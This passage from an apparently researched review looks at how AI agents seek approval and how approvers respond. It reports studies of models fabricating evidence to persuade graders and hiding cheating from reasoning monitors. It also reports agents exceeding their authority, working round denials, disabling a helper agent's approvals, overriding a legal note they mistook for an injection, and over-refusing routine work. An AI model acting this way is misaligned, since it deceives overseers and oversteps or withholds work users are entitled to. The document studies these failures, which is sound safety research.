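| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Training with learned approval seems to have preserved safety but lost nearly all usefulness, though the experiment is too small to establish either result. The figures for ordinary training and exact approval come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, based on runs of about a million steps. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 steps, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Longer training could have produced either a competent agent or one that exploited the classifiers' mistakes.

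### How agents learn to please a grader

Training on human judgement can produce misleading answers even in earlier, much weaker models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings, or a model's imitation of them, supply the reward. They found that this imperfect reward taught language models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. When they instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations had become unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. An agent can therefore get better at its job without getting more approvals, which makes the approval rate a flawed measure of quality.

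In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) made the grader's agreement almost the entire reward. Small language models played the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court, using a fixed list of evidence. The grader, a larger model, played the juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of three arguments. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small amount for correct formatting, and did not depend on whether the arguments were true.

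After 100 training steps, the models were far more persuasive. The smaller model raised a stubborn juror's belief, which started at 10%, by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per case, such as misrepresenting evidence or pressing the juror to change its belief. Training against a more sceptical juror did not prevent fabrication, as false information appeared in nearly all cases with the stubborn juror and in 73% with a neutral one. The models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they had not trained on.

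The reward did not specifically require dishonesty. Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 arguments and found that misrepresentation and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a change of belief, but so were some honest strategies, including appeals to logic. Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate, because later versions of the models were worse at recognising their own inventions when asked whether the claims were true. Training the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. The best compromise between honesty and persuasion combined instructions on acceptable strategies, a penalty for misaligned ones and a few honest examples to imitate.

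An agent that requests permission is also trying to get a yes, so a similar reward could teach it to invent reasons for its actions. But the result may not carry over, because the juror was a language model, which may accept claims that a person would question, and a prosecutor's job is to persuade. An agent that asks to delete files has fewer ways to argue its case, and the approver may be able to check the files.

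These results could come from habits that happened to score well, without the model having learned anything about its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader and developer agree. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader and developer disagree doesn't work well, because capable models often recognise the test.

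Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. In one test, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in the same training run, broke the promise.

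| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so the larger change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

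The increase seems specific to graders. In 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues used the same method on matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions of o3 more often followed the grader over users, leadership and an invented EU law. When the documents put any two of those other parties in conflict, o3's preference between them changed comparatively little during training. However, the increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results on the other two were mixed. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released.

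A model with this disposition would ask permission when it believed graders reward asking, and skip asking when it believed they reward finishing. Like an agent that obeys instructions, it could reverse its behaviour even if the harm at stake stayed the same. The same method could test this with documents in which the grader rewards finished work but the developer wants the agent to ask first.

Graders can also change what a model discloses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that applied training pressure to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

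In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating at about the same rate. This is better evidence than the loan experiment that grading what a model writes can cause concealment, although it comes from a single run that did not contribute to a released model. If approvers read an agent's reasoning and refuse whatever the agent admits to, developers who train on those refusals could cause the same effect.

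### The approval feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues' proposed loop connects this kind of training to the weaknesses of human approvers. It can be stated as five premises, some much better supported by evidence than others.

1. *Approvers who handle many requests examine them less.* This has evidence. Trials and usage records of people approving coding agents, which a later section covers, measure the decline in attention.
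2. *Approvers who examine requests less say yes to proposals they would otherwise refuse.* This has indirect evidence. Olson and Sarter's pilots accepted flawed actions more often under time pressure, though time pressure is not the same as tiredness.
3. *Developers tune their products to approval.* This is partly documented. Cursor turns users' responses into reward, and some hospital researchers have trained models on clinicians' overrides. Neither example involves a coding agent trained on clicks at permission prompts.
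4. *Tuning rewards whatever tired approvers accept.* Wen and colleagues and Wei and colleagues provide evidence that training exploits a grader's weaknesses. Neither experiment compared tired graders with alert ones, so the application to tiredness is conjecture.
5. *The tuned product makes approvers examine requests even less.* This is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people trusted agreeable chatbots more, but nobody appears to have measured approvers' attention before and after an agent was tuned on their approvals.

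If the first four premises are true and the fifth is false, tuning would still produce agents that are good at getting past tired approvers, but the approvers would not keep getting worse, so there would be no loop. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential".

The fourth premise also depends on how tired approvers make mistakes. Suppose an agent can present the same purchase in a full account, with its drawbacks, or in a smooth summary. Alert approvers allow 80% of the full accounts and 60% of the summaries, because they notice what is missing. Tired approvers allow 70% of the full accounts, which are a nuisance to read, and 95% of the summaries. If a share *w* of the decisions comes from tired approvers, training on approvals favours the summary when

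0.95*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*) > 0.7*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*),

which happens when *w* is above about 44%. If the tired approvers instead allowed everything, they would add the same amount to both sides. The full account would then win as long as any alert approvers remained. Pure rubber-stamping weakens the training signal without turning it towards smooth summaries. The loop needs approvers who still say no sometimes, but for the wrong reasons.

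Developers can also use other signals, such as complaints and reversed actions, to lower the reward for a proposal that a tired person allowed, if the harm is discovered in time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies increasingly train on AI feedback instead of human feedback. They see this as a further loss of human correction, but it would also reduce the effect of tired people's approvals on training. An AI grader has its own weaknesses, as Wei and colleagues' juror did.

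Mitchell and colleagues propose checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent. One such measure is whether approvers catch planted errors, which are proposals the organisation already knows to be bad. The researchers suggest that an approver who misses one should take a break, move to other work or retrain. A developer could also leave that approver's recent decisions out of the training data, so that an approval counts as reward only when there is some evidence that the person was reading the proposals.

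## Tests of whether finished language models stop and ask

Outsiders can rarely inspect how a company trained its model, but they can test whether the finished model stops to ask for consent. Such tests show how the model tends to act in the situations tested. They cannot show which part of its training led it to act that way, even when the developer describes the training in outline, as OpenAI does for its agents.

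### Confirmation recall

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and act in a user's accounts. OpenAI trained it to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, measures this with confirmation recall:

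confirmation recall = actions the agent confirmed first ÷ all actions it should have confirmed.

The agent scored 91.0%, about the same as two versions of its predecessor, Operator, which scored 90.8% and 92.1%. It scored higher on critical actions, with 99.9% for high-stakes messages and 100% for both financial transactions and changes to access permissions. OpenAI considered the 91.0% an underestimate because the test had wrongly marked many cases as failures.

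Recall does not measure unnecessary requests. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, even though it would be exhausting to use. A fuller test would also count unnecessary requests, as the CIGAsk experiment did for clarifying questions.

By July 2026, OpenAI was training its models to follow a written confirmation policy. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one part of the policy covers high-risk actions on the whole platform, and another part is for the developers of individual products to adjust. The model reads the policy before it reads the user's request, so OpenAI can change when the model asks without retraining it. The scores have hardly moved over several generations:

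| Confirmation before | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| High-stakes communication | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Other actions that need it | 94% | 94% | 94% | 93% |

Yet the same card reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by doing things the user had not asked for, though this remained rare. The confirmation test covers a model operating a computer with a policy that tells it when to pause, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model behaves in a coding task where nobody has listed the actions that need consent.

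### Taking the policy away

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests each model with and without the confirmation policy. The models work in realistic office software for email, messaging, project management and sales. The tasks have ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. The test counts misaligned outcomes, such as leaked data or a purchase the user did not authorise.

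| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All misaligned outcomes, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All misaligned outcomes, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Without the policy, Astra's rates of misaligned outcomes overall and of unauthorised transactions are both 82% lower than Sol's. With the policy, which users get by default, they are 63% and 42% lower, respectively.

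The policy alone cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, almost as low as Astra's rate without a policy. Sol was evidently able to avoid most of these transactions but often did so only when it had written instructions. Removing the instruction to ask is one test for a learned aim, and on this test Sol looks more like an agent that obeys an instruction. Astra depends on the instructions much less, since some of its restraint persists without them.

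Astra's result has other possible explanations, however. The test counts bad outcomes, not requests for approval, so Astra may have avoided an unauthorised purchase by understanding the task better rather than by asking. OpenAI also changed a great deal between the two models, including the pre-training data and the grading during reinforcement learning. To credit the improvement to training on confirmations, researchers would need to compare two copies of one model, only one of which had that training.

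When it launched Astra, OpenAI also reported results from an internal test of computer use. Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% below that of GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% below that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which implies that Fable 5.1's rate was less than half of Sol's. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on Astra during training, so the comparison may favour Astra.

### After a denial, or no answer

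OpenAI built two further tests after Astra had finished training. Both begin just after something has blocked the agent. In the first, the block comes from Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The denial includes an instruction not to attempt anything similar. OpenAI found that Sol tried to get round the denial in 5% of runs, nearly always by attempting something similar, and that Astra did not try to get round it in any run.

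In the second test, the agent runs into a barrier in its environment, such as an access-denied error or a content restriction. Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. Both models therefore respected an explicit denial much more often than a bare error. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, since the second test mostly covers low-stakes situations. Software did the blocking in both tests, so neither shows how the models respond when a person says no.

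An agent can also weaken an approval step that applies to another agent, which a test of whether it confirms its own purchases would not detect. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra or Sol redo the last part of each conversation, and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one of Astra's cases, the user wanted a helper agent that would run every hour to fix failing tests and merge the changes. Without asking the user, Astra gave the helper more access than the job required and turned off approval for the helper's individual actions.

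In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent under test had pressured the human maintainer of a real software project to accept its code. For the Astra card, the institute based a simulated test on incidents of this kind. In the test, the agent faces a very difficult security exercise and appears to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

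Astra often asked for permission in these simulations (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its written reasoning shows that it had recognised the messages as automated. The request would still count towards confirmation recall, even though nobody had agreed. An agent that asks and then proceeds without an answer in effect operates under management by exception, even if its designers intended management by consent.

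These results are hard to interpret because Astra often expresses a suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such suspicions in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. When OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so this check could miss unwritten suspicions.

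### AuthorizationBench

Independent researchers have measured how often models from several companies consult the user. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. In a typical case, a user asks which emails could be archived or deleted, and the agent archives and deletes some of them. Even if nothing important is lost, the agent has overstepped because the user asked only for suggestions.

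Each of the 286 tasks specifies the user's instruction, what counts as completing it and which actions would exceed it. The software does not block the forbidden actions, and the agent can always complete the task without them. The agent can also contact a simulated user, who accepts proposals within the instruction, refuses those outside it and answers questions without granting new authority. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, making 6,864 runs in total.

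The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, reasoning effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. Overall, it was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to violations more often (23.5% of runs) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings (17.6%).

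The potential for harm also made little difference to whether agents took a forbidden action. In 91 pairs of tasks, the action threatened someone's safety or privacy in one version and was harmless in the other. Agents took it in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Agents that were more cautious when an action could cause harm should have shown a larger gap. Of the four models, only Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a statistically significant gap, taking the action in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 24.4% of the harmless ones.

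Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, ranging from 8.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 45.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The violation rate was 14.0% in runs with a consultation and 21.6% in runs without one. After adjustment for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of work, the odds of a violation were 40% lower when the agent had consulted the user.

This is a correlation, so asking may not be what kept the agents within their authority. Some tasks may make the limits easier to notice, so that an agent is both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. The adjustment accounts for broad types of work but not for differences between individual tasks. A direct test would run the same tasks with and without a way to contact the user.

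Even if asking caused the entire difference, and every agent asked in every run, the violation rate would fall only from 19.2% to about 14%. The simulated user refuses any forbidden action an agent proposes, so the remaining violations must involve actions the agent did not raise, took before asking or took despite a refusal. The benchmark counts any question as a consultation, even if an agent asks only which folder to use and later deletes the folder's contents without mentioning the deletion.

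AuthorizationBench has some limits as a measure of everyday behaviour. It tests only for the forbidden actions on each task's list, and its tasks are short, with a five-minute deadline. A language model graded the runs, though a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97% of its decisions about violations.

### Tempting shortcuts

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates in tasks designed to tempt the agent. Each of the 648 tasks in its Authorization Drift Benchmark can be completed within the agent's authority, but also offers an easier or more attractive route that exceeds it. In one example, the agent has to draft a follow-up email and already has the contact details it needs. An agent that exceeds its authority also reads private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

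Cao and colleagues define authority by four limits: which data the agent may read, which tools it may use, how far the task extends and how long the agent may continue. A run counts as drift if any action crosses one of these limits. Across 25,207 runs with 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models completed the most tasks, and their drift rates ranged from 0.43 to 0.61. Reading too much data was the most common violation for every model, usually in the early or middle part of a run. When agents extended the task too far or continued too long, they tended to do so in the second half of the run.

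The benchmark measures how agents respond to temptation when it is present, not how often it arises, so the result does not mean that capable agents exceed their authority in half of their everyday work. Cao and colleagues had two models each attempt every candidate task four times, and they kept a task only if at least two of the eight attempts drifted. One of these models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also had the highest drift rate in the final results, which this selection would partly explain.

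Drift was avoidable in most of the tasks. In 86% of those analysed, at least one run finished the job without crossing a limit, but a human check of 20 tasks found a workable permitted route in only 70%. Some of the limits also come from unstated professional norms, and users may disagree about whether an agent that reads an extra file has overstepped.

Adding structure around the agent reduced drift mainly by making the agent less able to complete tasks. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to write a plan and then execute it, its drift rate fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but the share of drift-free runs that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. The benchmark does not score whether an agent asks for wider access, so it cannot show whether an approval gate would have done better.

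### Phone agents that press "Allow"

An app's request to use a phone's microphone or contacts is an approval gate that the phone's owner normally answers, but an agent operating the phone can answer it instead. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models in this role, using 67 tasks in five Android apps. A permission request appeared at the third step of each task. Each model ran each task four times with different kinds of request, for 1,072 trials in total.

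Some requests were necessary, such as a clock app asking to send notifications so an alarm could sound. Others were for a minor convenience, had little to do with the task or involved sensitive access without good reason. If the clock app requested microphone access so the user could stop alarms by voice, an agent that was only setting an alarm was supposed to refuse or leave the decision to the user. Three outside experts largely agreed with these labels.

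With their usual instructions, the models granted between 25.6% and 69.2% of the unnecessary requests. The researchers then tried two additional instructions. The first was for the agent to ask itself whether the task required the permission. The second was to work through four steps and deny anything not strictly necessary. The table gives the share of necessary requests granted, then the share of unnecessary ones.

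| Model | Usual instructions | One question added | Four steps added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% / 69.2% | 94.0% / 22.7% | 31.8% / 0% |
| Qwen | 95.5% / 56.1% | 92.6% / 18.2% | 52.9% / 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% / 26.8% | 68.2% / 15.7% | 27.9% / 0.5% |
| GPT | 67.6% / 25.6% | 34.9% / 2.6% | 16.2% / 0% |

The gap between a model's two rates shows how well it told necessary requests from unnecessary ones. The single question widened this gap from 31 to 71 points for Gemini and from 39 to 74 for Qwen. For GPT the gap shrank from 42 to 32 points because the model started refusing many requests it should have granted. The four steps removed nearly all the unnecessary grants, but mostly by making the models refuse almost everything.

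The surrounding task also influenced the decision. In one comparison, the calendar app asked for access to contacts so that the user could share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar. Qwen granted this request in 0 of 10 trials when the agent was playing music and in 13 of 14 when it was working in the calendar. The other three models also granted it more often during the calendar task.

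The paper's title attributes the grants to a drive to complete the task. The experiments show that context changes the decision but do not establish a motive. The models may have learned from people, who often accept such requests out of habit, or they may trust a request that seems to fit the app in use. The study also scores pressing "Deny" the same as leaving the screen, so it provides little evidence of whether an agent would ask the phone's owner to decide. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, two of the models tested, are well behind the best models of late 2026.

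### Does capability make overstepping worse?

Cao and colleagues found that models that completed more tasks also drifted more. This is partly because an agent that fails to act cannot overstep. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in 2.9% of runs but completed only 27% of them. Model size alone does not explain the differences in drift. Among the Qwen models, drift was 0.45 at 4 billion parameters, 0.61 at 35 billion and 0.43 at 397 billion. In the Mistral family, the smallest model drifted most.

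Other tests found no steady relationship. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, tested six models in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services, using 20 ordinary tasks and 24 with an opportunity to do harm. When the agents had no guide to the tools, they completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in at most 4% of the others. With guides and some general rules, they could do the work, and the results on a common agent framework were as follows:

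| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% |

The weakest model was as unsafe as the strongest. Only 24 tasks tested safety, so the margins of error are wide, and the true rate for Opus could be anywhere from 8% to 40%. GPT-5.4's rate is low partly because the model was too cautious, refusing to do the work in 39 runs after misreading a routine warning.

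The surrounding software and instructions also affected how models behaved. One task included a legal note that nobody should amend the contracts until the client had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke this rule in the common framework. In Anthropic's own framework, it recognised the legal obstacle but classified the note as an attempt to override its instructions, and it changed all five contracts. One of its safety rules was to watch for such attempts.

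AuthorizationBench also found no link between how many tasks a configuration completed and how often it exceeded its authority. Across OpenAI's recent releases, overstepping rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and fell with GPT-6 Astra. Without the confirmation policy, the mid-priced GPT-5.6 model, Terra, had fewer misaligned outcomes (13.5%) than the flagship, Sol (18.8%), or the cheapest, Luna (19.7%).

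The most likely interpretation is that agents need a certain amount of skill before they can overstep at all, and that above this level their training, instructions and software matter more than further gains in skill. The evidence is weaker for the most capable models, because the strongest models in Cao and colleagues' study are well behind Astra, and Astra's low rates come mainly from tests that it may have recognised as tests.

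## Trials and usage records of people approving coding agents

Asking for approval makes an agent safer only if someone refuses its harmful requests. Much of the evidence on how often people do so comes from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens of permission prompts a day. This evidence is about how approvers and organisations behave, and cannot show whether an agent has learned to avoid being stopped.

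### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in its manual mode it asks the user before running most commands. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not that it was about permissions. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The research vendor running the study recorded whether the tester did.

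The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared this with auto mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

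Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which makes it possible to work out the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it allowed. People therefore tended to miss the same commands as the model, which makes a tired person a poor backup for it.

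The sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but the set-up could have biased the result up or down. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful commands look routine.

Each tester received only one planted command, so the trial does not show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or all testers read only a seventh of their prompts. A company could look for better approvers in the first case but would have to send them fewer requests in the second. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention lapses, unless the testers with the longest sessions were less careful from the start.

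Anthropic was also defending a product decision. It published the trial to explain why auto mode would become the default on most plans, and it says business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. It does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that rate, nobody can calculate whether an agent would benefit from asking these testers, so the earlier worked example had to assume 3%.

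### What approval rates can show

Usage records come from people doing their own work but rarely show which requests were harmful. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks rates this high suggest many users approve prompts without reading them.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If one request in a thousand is harmful, an approver who rejects only the harmful requests will approve 99.9%, while one who never looks will approve 100%. OpenAI's automated reviewer evaluates every request it receives and approves about 99% of them.

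Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read and object to some of what the agent shows them. But a plan gives a developer much more to disagree with than a command that runs some tests, and rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for changes. The difference between 3% and 39% could come from the content of the requests as much as from habit. The decline during the testers' sessions is better evidence of inattention, because the testers should have refused every planted command.

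People give mixed accounts of how carefully they review permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yet 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. The testers' results suggest that people overestimate how much extra care they take, or that they take it mainly on their own machines. In the survey, 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and the testers were working in one.

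Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about both in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also examined requests less closely, and they did not compensate with other safeguards.

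Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% said they often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports, and a developer who approves one low-risk type of action without close review may be making a sensible choice. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven types of action.

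Some people may have replaced approval with another form of oversight. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. A developer who watches the agent work and stops it when it goes wrong may supervise it well even if they approve every prompt.

### Turning the prompts off

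Many users see only some of the possible approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule allowing certain shell commands without asking. Most of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

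The share of dangerous commands that people refuse when prompted therefore overstates how much the approval step protects them. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions and people refused 13.6% of those they were prompted about, the overall refusal rate would be only about 10%, because a quarter of sessions have no prompts. Standing rules would lower it further.

OpenAI found the same habits among users of Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that "approval friction harms security" because frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, write rules that are much too permissive, or approve commands they don't fully understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizeable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python". One settings file always allowed a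 command that starts another copy of Codex with its restrictions off.

Trębacz and colleagues, whose company trains such agents, also write that because the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, there is "pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle". They give this as a reason for having a separate model make the approval decision, but they do not report a training experiment that tests it. OpenAI's later tests of finished models are only partly consistent with the claim, since those models rarely or never tried to get round the reviewer's denials.

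OpenAI's solution was to remove the person from nearly all of these decisions. Its *Running Codex safely* says that everyday low-risk actions should be "frictionless" while higher-risk ones stop for review. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and it needs approval only to go outside. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the result with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would interrupt the user. The automated reviewer approves 713 and denies seven. After the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue in four cases and asks the user in three.

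### Instructions not to ask

Shared instruction files can also remove the approval step. Sanko and Tian estimate that about one in seventeen of the "skills" that agents load contains a line reducing human oversight. About a third of these lines tell the agent to use a setting that suppresses prompts, 27% tell it to skip confirmation, and 16% tell it not to stop, for example between tasks. Of these lines, 70% apply unconditionally, so a line that makes sense in an automated test also applies when the agent is working on live systems.

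Most skill authors seem to have wanted convenience. The lines are more common in skills that run shell commands or install packages, where waiting for a person is probably most tedious. An agent can also do more damage with these skills. People who copy a skill rarely change what it says about oversight, so among families of near-identical skills with these lines, 2.4% account for half of the copies. A few maintainers could therefore fix much of the problem by adding a condition such as "only in automated tests".

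The same collection of skills has 2.7 times as many lines that tighten oversight as lines that loosen it. Sanko and Tian analysed the text of the files and did not test whether agents obey it. Where software enforces the approval step, an instruction not to ask for approval may have no effect.

### When files are lost

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, posted between February 2024 and March 2026, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. They judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of the reported incidents. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to run without asking, in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do, and some reports involved both. In one case, a user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

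The software around the agent was a cause in 218 reports and the model in 168, so user inattention is far from the only cause. For example, a prompt to run a setup script may look routine while the script contains code the user has never seen, and reading the prompt more carefully would not help much.

These reports cannot show how often approval gates fail, because people don't post about the times a prompt prevented a loss and are more likely to report dramatic accidents. They also don't show that users who turned off the prompts would otherwise have refused the harmful command. At a catch rate of 13.6%, most would have approved it. But the reports do show how severe the damage can be. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved a loss that was at least partly permanent.

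### Giving approvers better information

Researchers have tried several ways of redesigning the approval step so that people make better decisions or have fewer to make. The most direct is to show people more information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* proposed displaying the combined consequence of an agent's actions and tested the idea with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays.

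| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

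Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, that difference could be due to chance. The last two displays did equally badly on violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

Better decisions took about twice as long as those based on the short description, and participants found them more demanding. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration would take more than six and a half hours to review, so a detailed display is practical only if few requests reach the person.

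### Rules written in advance

Standing rules could reduce how often people are asked for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, 11 of them necessary and seven that went beyond what the user had asked. One group approved every action individually. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the person. A third group first set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

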